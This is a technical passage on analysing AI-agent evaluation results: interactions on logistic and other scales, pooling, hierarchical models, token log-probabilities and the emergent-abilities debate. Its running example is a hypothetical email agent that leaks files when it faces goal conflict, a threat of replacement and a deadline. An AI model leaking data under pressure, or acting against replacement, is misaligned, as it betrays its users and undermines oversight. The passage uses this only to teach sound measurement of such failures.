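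Noise can also look like an interaction, because the analysis assigns all leftover variation to some product of factors. To check for this, Sailer and Harms, in *High-order epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories* (2017), built artificial data sets with the same measurement error as the real ones but without the interactions they were testing. They compared how real and artificial interactions affected the likely order of mutations in evolution. In one *E. coli* data set, interactions of two to four mutations had larger effects than noise would explain, but the five-mutation interaction did not (p = 0.12). A tester can do the same by simulating failures from a fitted model without the interaction, using the real number of runs in each cell.

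### The dispute over high-order interactions

The method first estimates additive effects on the original scale, then uses those estimates to find the curve. If the scale is curved, the estimates are wrong, and Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) argue in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* that the method therefore cannot find the true curve. They add that converting measurements back through the curve greatly amplifies noise near the limits. Converting failure rates close to 0% or 100% to log-odds has the same effect.

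The alternative is to estimate the curve and the effects together, as Otwinowski and colleagues did with a flexible curve in 2018. Park and colleagues use a simpler one:

trait = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−s)),

where s is the sum of the effects and L and U are the lowest and highest measurable values. It has the same form as the earlier formula for guesses and lapses.

They reanalysed 20 experiments on proteins, with between 32 and 160,000 possible variants each, and tested every model on data left out of the fit. Additive effects explained a median of 91% of the variation with the curve and 59% without it. Adding interactions between pairs to the model with the curve raised this to 96%, and interactions among three added only about 2 points more. In an extreme case, 99.9% of variants were at the lower limit of measurement, and the curve raised the share explained by additive effects from 1%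 to 97%.

These results seem to contradict the average of 12.7% that Sailer and Harms found, but part of the difference may come from the choice of experiments. The 31.0% came from combinations of whole chromosomes in a fungus, whereas Park and colleagues studied only proteins. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* also reports that high-order interactions play a small role in a protein that binds DNA.

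Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, object on two grounds, one of which is that the apparent simplicity depends partly on how the analyst codes the factors. Their example has two mutations and a trait that is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. If the analyst codes absence and presence as 0 and 1, both separate effects are 0 and the interaction is 1. With −1 and +1 instead, the two separate effects and the interaction are each 1/4. Both codings give identical predictions, but under the second, the separate effects account for two-thirds of the variation.

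The contrast is greater with three factors. If an agent fails only when all three pressures are present, then under −1 and +1 coding, single factors account for 43% of the variation, pairs for 43% and the three-factor interaction for just 14%. A small share of variation from high-order terms therefore doesn't rule out a failure that requires every condition.

Many of the 20 experiments measured a free energy, and biochemists already expect effects on free energy to add. Dupic and colleagues also object to adding a curve in these cases, because they see no reason for one and think it could distort the interpretation. Park and colleagues respond to the general point in their paper, noting that instruments can measure even free energy only within limits.

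Neither side can settle this dispute by showing that its terms predict new measurements, because a curve creates high-order interactions that are perfectly repeatable on the original scale, like the −28 points in the email test. For one of the disputed data sets, Dupic and colleagues found that a model with interactions among up to five mutations and no curve predicted best. That result doesn't show whether the model's interaction terms came from a curve or from specific interactions among the mutations.

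Fitting some curve is easier to justify for failure rates, which must lie between 0 and 1, than for free energies. The objection is stronger if a tester has already converted the results to log-odds and then wants to fit another curve to them.

### Product terms in a logistic regression

Most testers will not estimate a curve from scratch. They will use logistic regression, which fixes the curve in advance and estimates the effects on it:

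log-odds = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + b3x3 + b12x1x2 + b13x1x3 + b23x2x3 + b123x1x2x3.

Each x is 1 if its factor is present and 0 if absent. The coefficient b12 is then the two-factor contrast in log-odds when the third factor is absent, and b123 is the three-factor contrast. In the email example, all four product coefficients are zero.

This regression uses the log-odds transformation as its link function. An analyst can compare it with other links, such as the probit, usually with information criteria, which are scores that reward a good fit and penalise extra coefficients. These criteria cannot choose between links when the regression has all eight coefficients, because it then reproduces the eight rates exactly under any link. The comparison works only if the analyst leaves out some product terms, which means assuming that few interactions are needed on the right scale.

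Telling similar links apart also takes a lot of data. On the probit scale, two of the email agent's pressures have a contrast of +0.26 when the third is absent. With 100 runs per cell, the standard error of that contrast is 0.40. It would take almost 1,000 runs per cell for the contrast to reach twice its standard error. A small interaction in log-odds may therefore come from a slightly wrong curve, and few experiments are large enough to rule that out.

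The product coefficient that software reports measures the interaction in log-odds, not in rates. The economists Chunrong Ai and Edward Norton warned against confusing the two in 2003. Within one experiment, the same coefficient can correspond to interactions in rates of opposite sign. Suppose the coefficient for goal conflict and threat is −1, so the two dampen each other in log-odds, and everything else is as before. Without the deadline, the four rates are 1.8%, 11.9%, 11.9% and 26.9%, which gives a contrast of +5 points. With the deadline, they are 11.9%, 50%, 50% and 73.1%, which gives −15 points.

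If the factors vary continuously, the interaction in rates at any point is

p(1 − p) × b12 + p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) × (b1 + b12x2)(b2 + b12x1),

for a model with two factors. If b12 is zero, only the second part remains, and it matches the earlier shortcut for the contrast that the curve alone produces. An analyst interested in rates should therefore use the fitted model to predict the rate in each cell, calculate the contrast from those predictions and give it its own confidence interval. The p-value of the product coefficient tests a different hypothesis.

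The opposite mistake is to fit a linear regression to yes-or-no outcomes and treat its product term as evidence about the latent tendency. In *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) simulated outcomes from a logistic model with two predictors and no interaction, creating 10,000 data sets for each setting. When the baseline log-odds were 0, linear regression found false interactions at about the intended rate of 5%. When the baseline was 2, it found far too many, and larger samples increased the rate. Logistic regression stayed at 5% throughout. Linear regression fails here because its product coefficient converges to a nonzero value, which more data make easier to detect. For moderate effects, this value is roughly −b0b1b2/8, where b0 is the baseline log-odds and b1 and b2 are the predictors' logistic coefficients.

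They also cite a study of genetic risk, trauma and major depression that found a significant interaction with linear regression but none with logistic regression. The same error can occur with counts. If a tester counts how many files the agent leaks in each run, and each pressure multiplies the expected number, a linear regression will find an interaction that a Poisson regression, which is designed for counts, will not.

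Logistic regression did well in these simulations partly because Domingue and colleagues generated the data with a logistic curve. The interactions found by the linear model describe the rates correctly but are false as claims about the latent tendency.

Some evidence suggests that a fixed curve without interactions can predict how language models handle combinations of instructions. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews an experiment by Harada and colleagues, who gave models up to ten instructions at once and recorded how often an answer followed all of them. Predictions from a logistic regression with one predictor, the number of instructions, were off by about 10%, even for combinations not used to fit it. That is useful for forecasting, but with an error of that size, particular instructions could still be interfering with each other.

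### The pooling trap

In the earlier example, where a quarter of scenarios were susceptible, effects added in log-odds within each scenario but not in the pooled data. The same can happen when every scenario responds to the pressures. Suppose half the scenarios have baseline log-odds of −6 and the other half have baseline log-odds of 0. Goal conflict and the threat each add 2 to the log-odds in every scenario, and they don't interact.

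| | Neither | One factor | Both | Contrast in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0.2% | 1.8% | 11.9% | 0 |
| Second type | 50.0% | 88.1% | 98.2% | 0 |
| Average | 25.1% | 44.9% | 55.1% | −0.48 |

The average rates correspond to log-odds of −1.09, −0.20 and +0.20. The first pressure seems to add 0.89 and the second only 0.41, so the pressures appear to dampen each other. With 1,000 runs per cell, an ordinary logistic regression would estimate the interaction at −0.48, with a standard error of about 0.13, which the experimenter would report as highly significant.

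The averages rise quickly at first, as the second type of scenario approaches its ceiling, and then more slowly, because the first type is still close to its floor. A logistic curve can't reproduce that shape without a product term. Fitting a separate baseline for each type, as before, removes the interaction and recovers the correct effect of 2.

In practice the types are rarely labeled, so the analyst has to give each scenario its own baseline. This works well with many runs of each scenario, but with few runs it causes a different error. In the extreme case, where each scenario has one run with the threat and one without, a standard logistic regression with a separate baseline for every scenario will estimate an effect of about 4 when the true effect is 2, however many scenarios there are.

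### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model is a compromise between one shared baseline and separate ones. It gives each scenario its own baseline but assumes that the baselines all come from a common distribution, and it estimates that distribution's centre and spread from the data. The fewer runs a scenario has, the more its baseline estimate depends on data from the other scenarios. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

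In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) provide a framework and software for this kind of analysis in AI evaluations. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, where researchers often have to draw conclusions from a small number of expensive runs. Their basic model for yes-or-no outcomes is a logistic regression, which they extend to nested data, in which repeated attempts belong to a question, questions belong to a subject area, and several AI models answer the same questions. The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts from explicit assumptions about plausible values and returns a range of values for every effect. They argue that this keeps estimates stable even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

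For the email agent, an analyst could fit two models. Both would have a baseline for each scenario and additive effects of the pressures, and the second would also have product terms. Luettgau and colleagues compare models with information criteria, which estimate how well each model would predict new data. If the product terms don't improve that estimate, the experiment gives little reason to claim an interaction in log-odds. The analyst should also let the effect of each pressure vary between scenarios, because a threat may work in some scenarios and not in others, and separate baselines don't account for that.

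Ignoring the grouping distorts the uncertainty as well. Kutomanov cites Miller's finding that accounting for related questions made standard errors up to three times larger. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* finds that methods that ignore the grouping give biased estimates, which can make models seem to differ when they do not. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning varied a quarter as much as those from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results.

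However, the analyst still has to choose the curve when using a hierarchical model. HiBayES's basic model for yes-or-no outcomes assumes that effects add in log-odds within each scenario. If a grader's mistakes keep the measured failure rate from falling below 2%, partial pooling will not correct that assumption.

### When the curve and the interactions look the same

Some interactions have exactly the same effect on the data as a curve. Suppose each of three pressures adds 2 to baseline log-odds of −4, and each pair present adds 1 more. The log-odds for zero to three pressures are −4, −2, 1 and 5, and the failure rates are 1.8%, 11.9%, 73.1% and 99.3%. An agent with no interactions and a steeper curve would produce the same four rates. More runs could not distinguish the two agents, because in both cases the failure rate depends only on how many pressures are present.

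A flexible curve can also absorb an interaction that involves only particular factors. Return to the cell with goal conflict and a threat but no deadline, and suppose that its rate is 20%, instead of the 50% that additive log-odds would give. The additive predictions and the observed rates are then:

| Active factors | Additive prediction | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.2% | 1.8% |
| Goal conflict or threat alone | 11.4% | 11.9% |
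| Deadline alone | 26.4% | 11.9% |
| Goal conflict and threat | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| Deadline and one other | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| All three | 73.6% | 88.1% |

The observed rates never fall as the predictions rise. A curve that stays level between predictions of 11% and 26% and then climbs will pass through all eight cells, and the analyst will find no interaction. A logistic regression would give a two-factor interaction of −1.39 without the deadline and a three-factor interaction of +1.39. The right description depends on whether the agent's true curve has that level stretch, and these eight rates provide no independent evidence about it.

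Sailer and Harms recognise that a more complicated curve takes more variation away from the interactions, and that a sufficiently flexible polynomial would leave none. They recommend the simplest curve that captures the overall shape without fitting noise. This rule is sensible, but it favours one explanation from the start, and the analyst should state that preference as an assumption.

Larger designs make it easier to separate interactions from the effect of the curve. Three factors with two levels each give eight rates. A baseline and three effects use four of them, and a curve with unknown upper and lower limits uses two more, which leaves only two to estimate four possible interactions. Ten such factors give 1,024 rates, and the same curve still needs only two numbers. An analyst can then leave out some of the rates, fit the curve to the rest and check whether it predicts the missing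 ones.

The cells also have to be away from the limits. Park and colleagues describe two protein experiments with 65,536 variants each. In one, almost no variants were at a limit, and 99 randomly chosen variants were enough to predict the rest with an R² of 0.9. In the other, 99.9% were at the lower limit, and the same accuracy required more than 16,000 variants, even though ten additive effects explained nearly everything. A tester whose agent almost never fails in most cells has the same problem as the second experiment, so testing more combinations at the same baseline will add little.

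## Measuring token log-probabilities instead of outcomes

When an agent almost never fails in most cells, a tester with access to the model's internal scores can use a measurement that has no floor: the log-probability that the email agent writes a particular token, such as the one that begins a leak. This value is finite for every cell, even where 200 runs would produce no failures. But every step between a token's log-probability and the outcome can create, remove or reverse an interaction.

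### From a log-probability to a graded answer

The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written:

log P(answer) = log p(t1) + log p(t2 | t1) + … + log p(tL | t1, …, tL−1).

To calculate an answer's log-probability, the tester feeds the model the prompt and the answer together and reads off the probability of each answer token. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, their product is 0.684 and the answer's log-probability is −0.38.

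Every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability, so benchmarks often divide the total by the answer's length. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a common procedure for multiple-choice tests, which divides each option's total by its number of characters and takes the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. Dividing can change which option that is. A 10-character option with a log-probability of −3 has a higher total than a 30-character option with −6, but a lower average per character (−0.30 against −0.20). Dividing by length shrinks an interaction contrast without creating one if all cells use the same answer, but it can create one if a factor such as output format changes the length.

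The outcome also depends on the probabilities of the other options. Suppose a factor raises the probability of the correct option from 1% to 2% and that of the only wrong option from 1% to 4%. The correct option's log-probability rises, but its share of the two options' combined probability falls from 50% to 33%. The outcome is therefore not an increasing function of the correct option's log-probability, and a rank-order test on token scores doesn't carry over to outcomes.

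The software then chooses a token, either by sampling, which means drawing one at random according to the tokens' probabilities, or by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable one.

Outcomes also depend on grading, and a grader may accept many wordings of an answer, while a log-probability usually refers to one. If a formatting instruction lowers the probability of one correct wording from 60% to 20% and raises that of another from 10% to 50%, the model is right 70% of the time with or without the instruction, but the first wording's log-probability drops by 1.10 nats.

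Averaging log-probabilities over questions and converting back to a probability also doesn't give expected accuracy. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% on one question and 1% on another, its expected accuracy is 45.5%, but averaging the two log-probabilities and converting back gives 9.5%.

### One token or five

Suppose a correct answer is one token long, and the model writes it with a probability of 98% at baseline, 90% under either of two pressures and 82.7% under both. Each pressure multiplies the chance of success by 0.918, so the effects add exactly in the log-probability of the correct answer. (In terms of failures, this is the log(1 − p) scale, on which independent chances to fail add.)

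Now suppose the answer is five tokens long, each token has these same probabilities, and the grader accepts only an exact match. The success rates are the fifth powers of the old ones, so the failure rates are 9.6%, 41.0%, 41.0% and 61.4%. The interaction contrast is −10.9 points.

| Tokens in the answer | Neither pressure | One pressure | Both | Contrast in failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 10.0% | 17.3% | −0.7 points |
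| 5 | 9.6% | 41.0% | 61.4% | −10.9 points |
| 20 | 33.2% | 87.8% | 97.8% | −44.7 points |
| 100 | 86.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | −13.3 points |

The contrast in log-probability is zero in every row. In failure rates it equals

−s^L × (1 − r^L)²,

where s is the baseline success rate per token, r is the factor by which each pressure multiplies it, and L is the number of tokens. It grows with length until the ceiling compresses all the cells. An experimenter who asks for a five-token answer instead of a one-token answer will measure an interaction about 17 times as large, although each pressure does exactly the same thing to each token.

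### Sampling or taking the top token

The failure rates in that table apply only if the software samples from the model's own probabilities. Under greedy decoding, every failure rate would be zero. Even with both pressures, each correct token has a probability of 82.7%, so no other token can be more likely.

The outcome of greedy decoding depends on the margin, which is the log-probability of one token minus that of its most likely alternative. Suppose the email agent must choose between a token for leaking the file and a token for refusing. The margin in favour of leaking is −3 at baseline, and each pressure adds 2.

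| | Neither pressure | One pressure | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −3 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Failure rate, sampling | 4.7% | 26.9% | 73.1% | +24.1 points |
| Failure rate, greedy | 0% | 0% | 100% | +100 points |

Under greedy decoding, the agent never fails when the margin is below zero and always fails when it is above zero. The agent therefore appears to need both pressures to fail, although each pressure moves the margin by the same amount with or without the other. If the margin started at −1, either pressure alone would cause failure and the contrast would be −100 points. If it started at −5, the agent would never fail and the contrast would be zero.

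Many testers use a setting in between. Sampling software divides the model's scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the margins, which raises the contrast in the example from 24.1 points to 64.5. Two laboratories that sample at different temperatures can therefore report very different interactions for the same model.

Scoring more prompts can smooth out a greedy step, but more runs of one prompt can't, because the output will normally be the same each time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, writes such a score as the probability that a continuous latent score exceeds a threshold, and points out that this probability can change sharply while the latent score changes smoothly. If the margins in the example are normally distributed across prompts with a standard deviation of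 2, the greedy failure rates become 6.7%, 30.9%, 30.9% and 69.1%. This is the noisy threshold described earlier, with variation between prompts as the noise, and the effects add on the probit scale.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

The same arithmetic was central to a dispute over whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called abilities "emergent" if they are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. It considered whether exact matching, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer, could explain the sudden jumps in performance. On three text-generation tasks, the jumps remained under scores that give partial credit, so the paper concluded that exact matching was not a complete explanation.

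Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric caused most of the reported jumps. They assumed that the probability of each correct token rises smoothly with model size. Accuracy on an answer of L tokens is then roughly that probability to the power of L. As the per-token probability rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, accuracy on five-token answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. They acknowledged that the formula treats tokens as independent, which is not strictly true.

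They tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped with model size. The same outputs improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance, which roughly counts the wrong tokens. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models, which had seemed unable to do the tasks, scored above chance.

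More than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that depends on which option the model ranks first. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps in the multiple-choice grade, but these disappeared under the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the model's probabilities.

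An experimenter who varies model size along with a prompt feature faces the same problem. Suppose the feature multiplies per-token success by 1.1 in two models, from 50% to 55% in the small one and from 80% to 88% in the large one. With five-token answers, accuracy rises by 1.9 points in the small model and by 20.0 points in the large one. The feature appears to work only in the large model, but its effect on the log-probability is the same in both.

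### How competing answers weaken the link

A follow-up paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), found that a smoother metric is not enough to make multiple-choice results predictable. For five model families on twelve benchmarks, it measured how closely the score on each question tracked training compute at each stage of the calculation from log-probability to accuracy.

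On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated with computation at above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities didn't change these correlations, because they were rank correlations and the conversion preserves order. The researchers then divided the correct option's probability by the total for all the options, and the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, but switching to accuracy weakened the correlations again. Across all models and benchmarks, the metrics followed this order, from strongest correlation to weakest, in 82% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the type of correlation.

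The drop came from the probabilities of the wrong options. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 40% is right if three wrong options share the rest equally, but wrong if one of them has most of it. For a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such differences don't cancel out when averaged over many questions. A tester who records only the correct token's log-probability will therefore miss part of what determines the outcome. Also recording the log-probability of the most probable wrong option takes almost no extra work and gives the margin between the two.

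### Jumps that remain on continuous scales

Several researchers reject the claim that sudden abilities are only an artefact of measurement. Some of their objections concern token edit distance, which treats a wrong first digit as no worse than a wrong last digit. Answering 9,123 instead of 2,123 counts as one error, although the answer is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tried the measure on a word-unscrambling task and found that it barely separated easy questions from hard ones and was only weakly related to exact match, the measure most people care about. A smooth curve on such a measure is poor evidence that the ability grows smoothly.

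The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script, show jumps that a change of metric does not explain. It also criticises the formula used to detect jumps in BIG-Bench. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% for four models of increasing size would fall below the formula's threshold for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

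Another objection is that jumps also occur on continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored partly trained models on two multiple-choice benchmarks and plotted the results against training loss, the average negative log-probability of the training text. Performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a threshold, whether the measure was accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score.

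This shows that grading thresholds are not the whole explanation, but a continuous scale can still be curved. If a log-probability rises in equal steps from −8 to −6, −4 and −2, the probability rises from 0.03% to 0.25%, 1.8% and 13.5%, which looks flat and then steep on a graph. A jump in probability may therefore reflect steady progress in log-probability.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) avoids this problem by staying on the logarithmic scale. It trained many copies of a model on addition, changing only the random starting values, and scored each copy by its lowest token log-probability. The copies still fell into separate clusters.

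*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for a cause inside the model. It studied ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small models with copies saved at many points in training. When a model had to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. At the same time, certain attention heads (components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on) changed from a nearly uniform pattern to a specific one. Copying the new patterns of 16 heads into the earlier model reproduced most of the improvement.

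That experiment plots probability, not log-probability, so the curve could exaggerate the jump. But Baherwani and colleagues also trained a one-layer model on an artificial task in which each output depends on three of 16 input bits. The loss on each output token, which is the token's negative log-probability, also stayed flat and then dropped sharply. Each drop came when the model learned which three bits mattered for that output. The Pythia models are small and the second task is artificial, but together the two experiments are good evidence that some jumps reflect real changes inside the model.

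The most recent accounts accept part of each side's case. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, and researchers still can't say in general which changes in behaviour reflect a change in mechanism. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) gives more weight to the explanation based on the choice of metric, but also cites the evidence that abilities appear once loss falls below a certain level.

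### Forecasting outcomes from log-probabilities

If log-probabilities were the natural scale for performance, forecasts that go through them should beat forecasts that don't. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, compared the two at Apple, using 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. The usual method predicts the log-probability of the correct answer from the amount of training computation, C, and then converts it to accuracy with a straight line or a logistic curve. They instead fitted accuracy, Q, directly:

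−log Q = A / C^α,

where A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first subtracted the score expected from guessing, as in the correction described earlier.

When Krajewski and colleagues predicted the accuracy of larger models, the direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for the two versions of the usual two-stage method. They attribute the difference to errors that build up over the two stages. The conversion to accuracy fitted well, with R² above 0.95 for most of the log-probability measures and similar scores they tried, so a log-probability can be closely related to accuracy and still be a poor way to predict it. They also note that it isn't obvious which log-probability to use for computer code or free text.

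*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that methods based on one average loss and one logistic curve are too rigid. Its alternative is a neural network that predicts accuracy from the probabilities of individual tokens and the model's earlier results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) finds little consensus on how to make such predictions. This literature is a reason for testers to measure the outcome as well as the token score when they try to explain a failure, and to check how the outcome depends on the score in every cell.

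### Interactions among the words of a prompt

Some researchers use token scores to look for interactions inside a single prompt. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, treat every word of a question and its answer options as a factor with two levels, visible or masked. (They are a different team from the one that studied questions about long documents.) Their outcome, v, is the log-odds of the correct answer token. For any set of words S, the interaction is

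I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) × v(S′),

where the sum runs over every subset S′ of S, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S′) is the log-odds when the model sees the words in S′ and the others are masked. For two or three words, this is the ordinary two-factor or three-factor contrast in log-odds.

A question with n words has 2ⁿ masked versions. The interactions, together with the score when every word is masked, reproduce all 2ⁿ scores exactly. This is an algebraic identity that holds for any score, just as a regression with eight coefficients reproduces eight failure rates under any link function. It therefore does not guarantee that the interactions are faithful to the model, although Qin and colleagues present it as doing so.

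The orders that come out therefore belong to the chosen score. Suppose three words each add 2 to log-odds that start at −4, like the three pressures in the earlier example. The same model has these interactions on three scales:

| Output score | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | +2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-probability | +1.89 | −0.46 | −0.41 |
| Probability | +10.1 points | +28.0 points | −28.0 points |

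The model responds to each word separately on the log-odds scale, but seems to combine all three on the other scales. This is because the effects add in log-odds, and converting them nonlinearly to another scale introduces higher-order interactions. If the effects added in log-probability instead, the log-odds scale would show spurious interactions.

Qin and colleagues make a better argument from sparsity. They found that the largest 3% to 5% of the interactions closely approximated the model's scores. This is an empirical result, so it could have turned out otherwise. Sparsity also gives a way to compare output scores, since a score that needs fewer interactions describes the model more simply. In the table, log-odds need three terms and the other two scales need seven.

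The number of interactions also depends on the form of the terms. Qin and colleagues split the output into two parts. They explain one with AND interactions, which require all the words in a set, and the other with OR interactions, which require at least one. If "terrible" and "awful" each make a review negative, and having both adds nothing, one OR term is enough. Using only AND terms would take three terms, with +1 for each word and −1 for the pair. Using both kinds gives twice as many terms as there are masked versions, so many solutions fit the data, and Qin and colleagues look for a sparse one.

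They applied this to 50 open-source models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, using five prompt templates that differed only in details such as capitalization and separators. Even when changing the template did not change the model's answer, 60% to 80% of the large interactions in their case studies reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. In one question about animals that do not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

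They then grouped the interactions by order. Low-order interactions involved up to a third of the words in the question and options, high-order interactions involved more than two-thirds, and mid-order interactions fell in between. In a 12-word text, an interaction among four words counts as low-order, although it would be high-order in the terms used so far. High-order interactions changed the most between templates and low-order interactions the least. Fine-tuning on instructions, larger size, worked examples in the prompt and a dense design, in which every part of the network processes every token, all made models more stable. All four helped mainly with low-order interactions.

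Part of the difference between orders may come from the formula, which adds and subtracts 2^k scores to compute an interaction among k words. If a new template shifts every score by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, an interaction between two words shifts by about 0.2 and one among eight words by about 1.6. High-order interactions would then look less stable even if the model handled complex and simple patterns alike. The real shifts are probably not independent, so this calculation shows only that the comparison needs a benchmark, such as the instability that random shifts of the observed size would produce.

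Qin and colleagues found similar patterns when they changed the cut-off for a large interaction, used open-ended questions or paraphrased the instructions, but these checks all kept log-odds as the output score. Repeating the analysis with log-probability or the margin would show whether the ranking of low and high orders depends on the choice of score. The results also depend on the mask, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that every way of hiding part of an input has weaknesses.

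### Where log-probabilities fail

Log-probabilities have no floor, which makes them useful for studying rare failures, but they can also show differences that rarely or never change behaviour. Suppose the log-probability of a leak is −30 at baseline, −25 under either pressure alone and −15 under both. The contrast is +5, a very large interaction. But even under both pressures, the agent would leak only about once in 3.3 million runs when sampling, and never under greedy decoding. Whether one leak in 3.3 million matters depends on how often the company runs the agent.

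Long answers are harder to measure this way. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. For these models, the probability of a leak is a sum over every line of reasoning that could precede it, and there are too many to list. A tester can sample some, calculate the probability of a leak after each, and average these probabilities, taking the logarithm only after averaging. The log-probability of one complete text is of little use here because it mostly reflects the wording. Even if every token had a probability of 99.9%, a text of 2,000 tokens would have a probability of only 13.5%.

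An agent's run also contains text that the model did not write, such as emails and the output of software tools. The agent can leak a file by attaching it, pasting it into a message or uploading it, and each route begins with different tokens. Jaipersaud and Creager's test avoided these problems by offering a choice between two one-token answers, but this made the situation less realistic. A tester can use that method to screen many combinations with little compute and then run the full agent on a sample of them.

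Many commercial models do not provide token log-probabilities. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report that OpenAI's API rejected requests for them from most GPT-5 models with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", though GPT-5.1 did return some. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user obtained them from GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off, but got an empty list when the answer had to follow a fixed data format. A tester who switches off reasoning to get log-probabilities is measuring the model in a different condition from the one most people use.

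An interface may return incomplete log-probabilities, or none. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* writes that OpenAI masks the values of tokens outside the 20 most likely, which would restore a floor in the range where rare failures lie. On Google's forum, a reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* said that Gemini did not yet support log-probabilities through its OpenAI-compatible interface, but the question concerned Gemini 2.0, so the answer may be out of date. These are individual users' reports about interfaces that change often, so a tester should send a trial request to the exact model and settings before designing an experiment around log-probabilities. A tester who runs a model with openly available weights can read every token's log-probability directly.

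## Deciding whether a failure needs several conditions at once

A tester who reports a three-factor interaction usually means that the agent fails only when all three conditions are present. The data can look like that even when the effects add in log-odds, as in the earlier example of rare failures under three pressures. In a more extreme case, the log-odds that the email agent leaks a file start at −14.6, and goal conflict, a threat of replacement and a tight deadline each add 5.

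| Active pressures | Log-odds | Failure rate | Expected failures in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14.6 | 0.00005% | 0 |
| One | −9.6 | 0.007% | 0.01 |
| Two | −4.6 | 1.0% | 2 |
| Three | 0.4 | 60% | 120 |

In 96% of experiments with 200 runs per cell, neither the baseline nor any of the three single-pressure cells has a failure. The cells with two pressures have about two failures each, which are easy to dismiss as grader error, and the cell with all three has about 120. The three-factor contrast is 57 percentage points. Yet each pressure multiplies the odds of a leak by 148, whether or not the other two are present.

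### The order depends on the cutoff

Testers often describe a failure by the smallest combination of conditions that triggers it. For that they need a rule for when a cell counts as failing. Suppose four pressures each add 2 to log-odds that start at −6:

| Active pressures | Failure rate | Cutoff at which this is the smallest failing combination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | |
| One | 1.8% | 1% |
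| Two | 11.9% | 10% |
| Three | 50% | 40% |
| Four | 88% | 80% |

Four testers with four reasonable cutoffs will report that the same agent needs one, two, three or four conditions to fail.

A tester who counts a cell as failing if any run fails is still applying a cutoff to the failure rate, and the number of runs sets that cutoff. With 10 runs per cell, a given single-pressure cell shows a failure in 17% of experiments and a given two-pressure cell in 72%, so the failure will tend to look as if it needs two pressures. With 200 runs, a single-pressure cell shows a failure in 97% of experiments, and even the baseline does in 39%, so the number of pressures the failure appears to need falls as the number of runs grows.

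### Software faults have a definite order

Looking for the smallest failing combination of conditions makes sense in ordinary software testing. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) count the conditions needed to trigger a fault. Their example is a microwave oven whose controller fails when two conditions hold: the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes. A given setting of the controls either triggers the fault or doesn't. If the faulty instruction runs only when both conditions hold, a single test with both will trigger the fault, however many tests with only one have passed.

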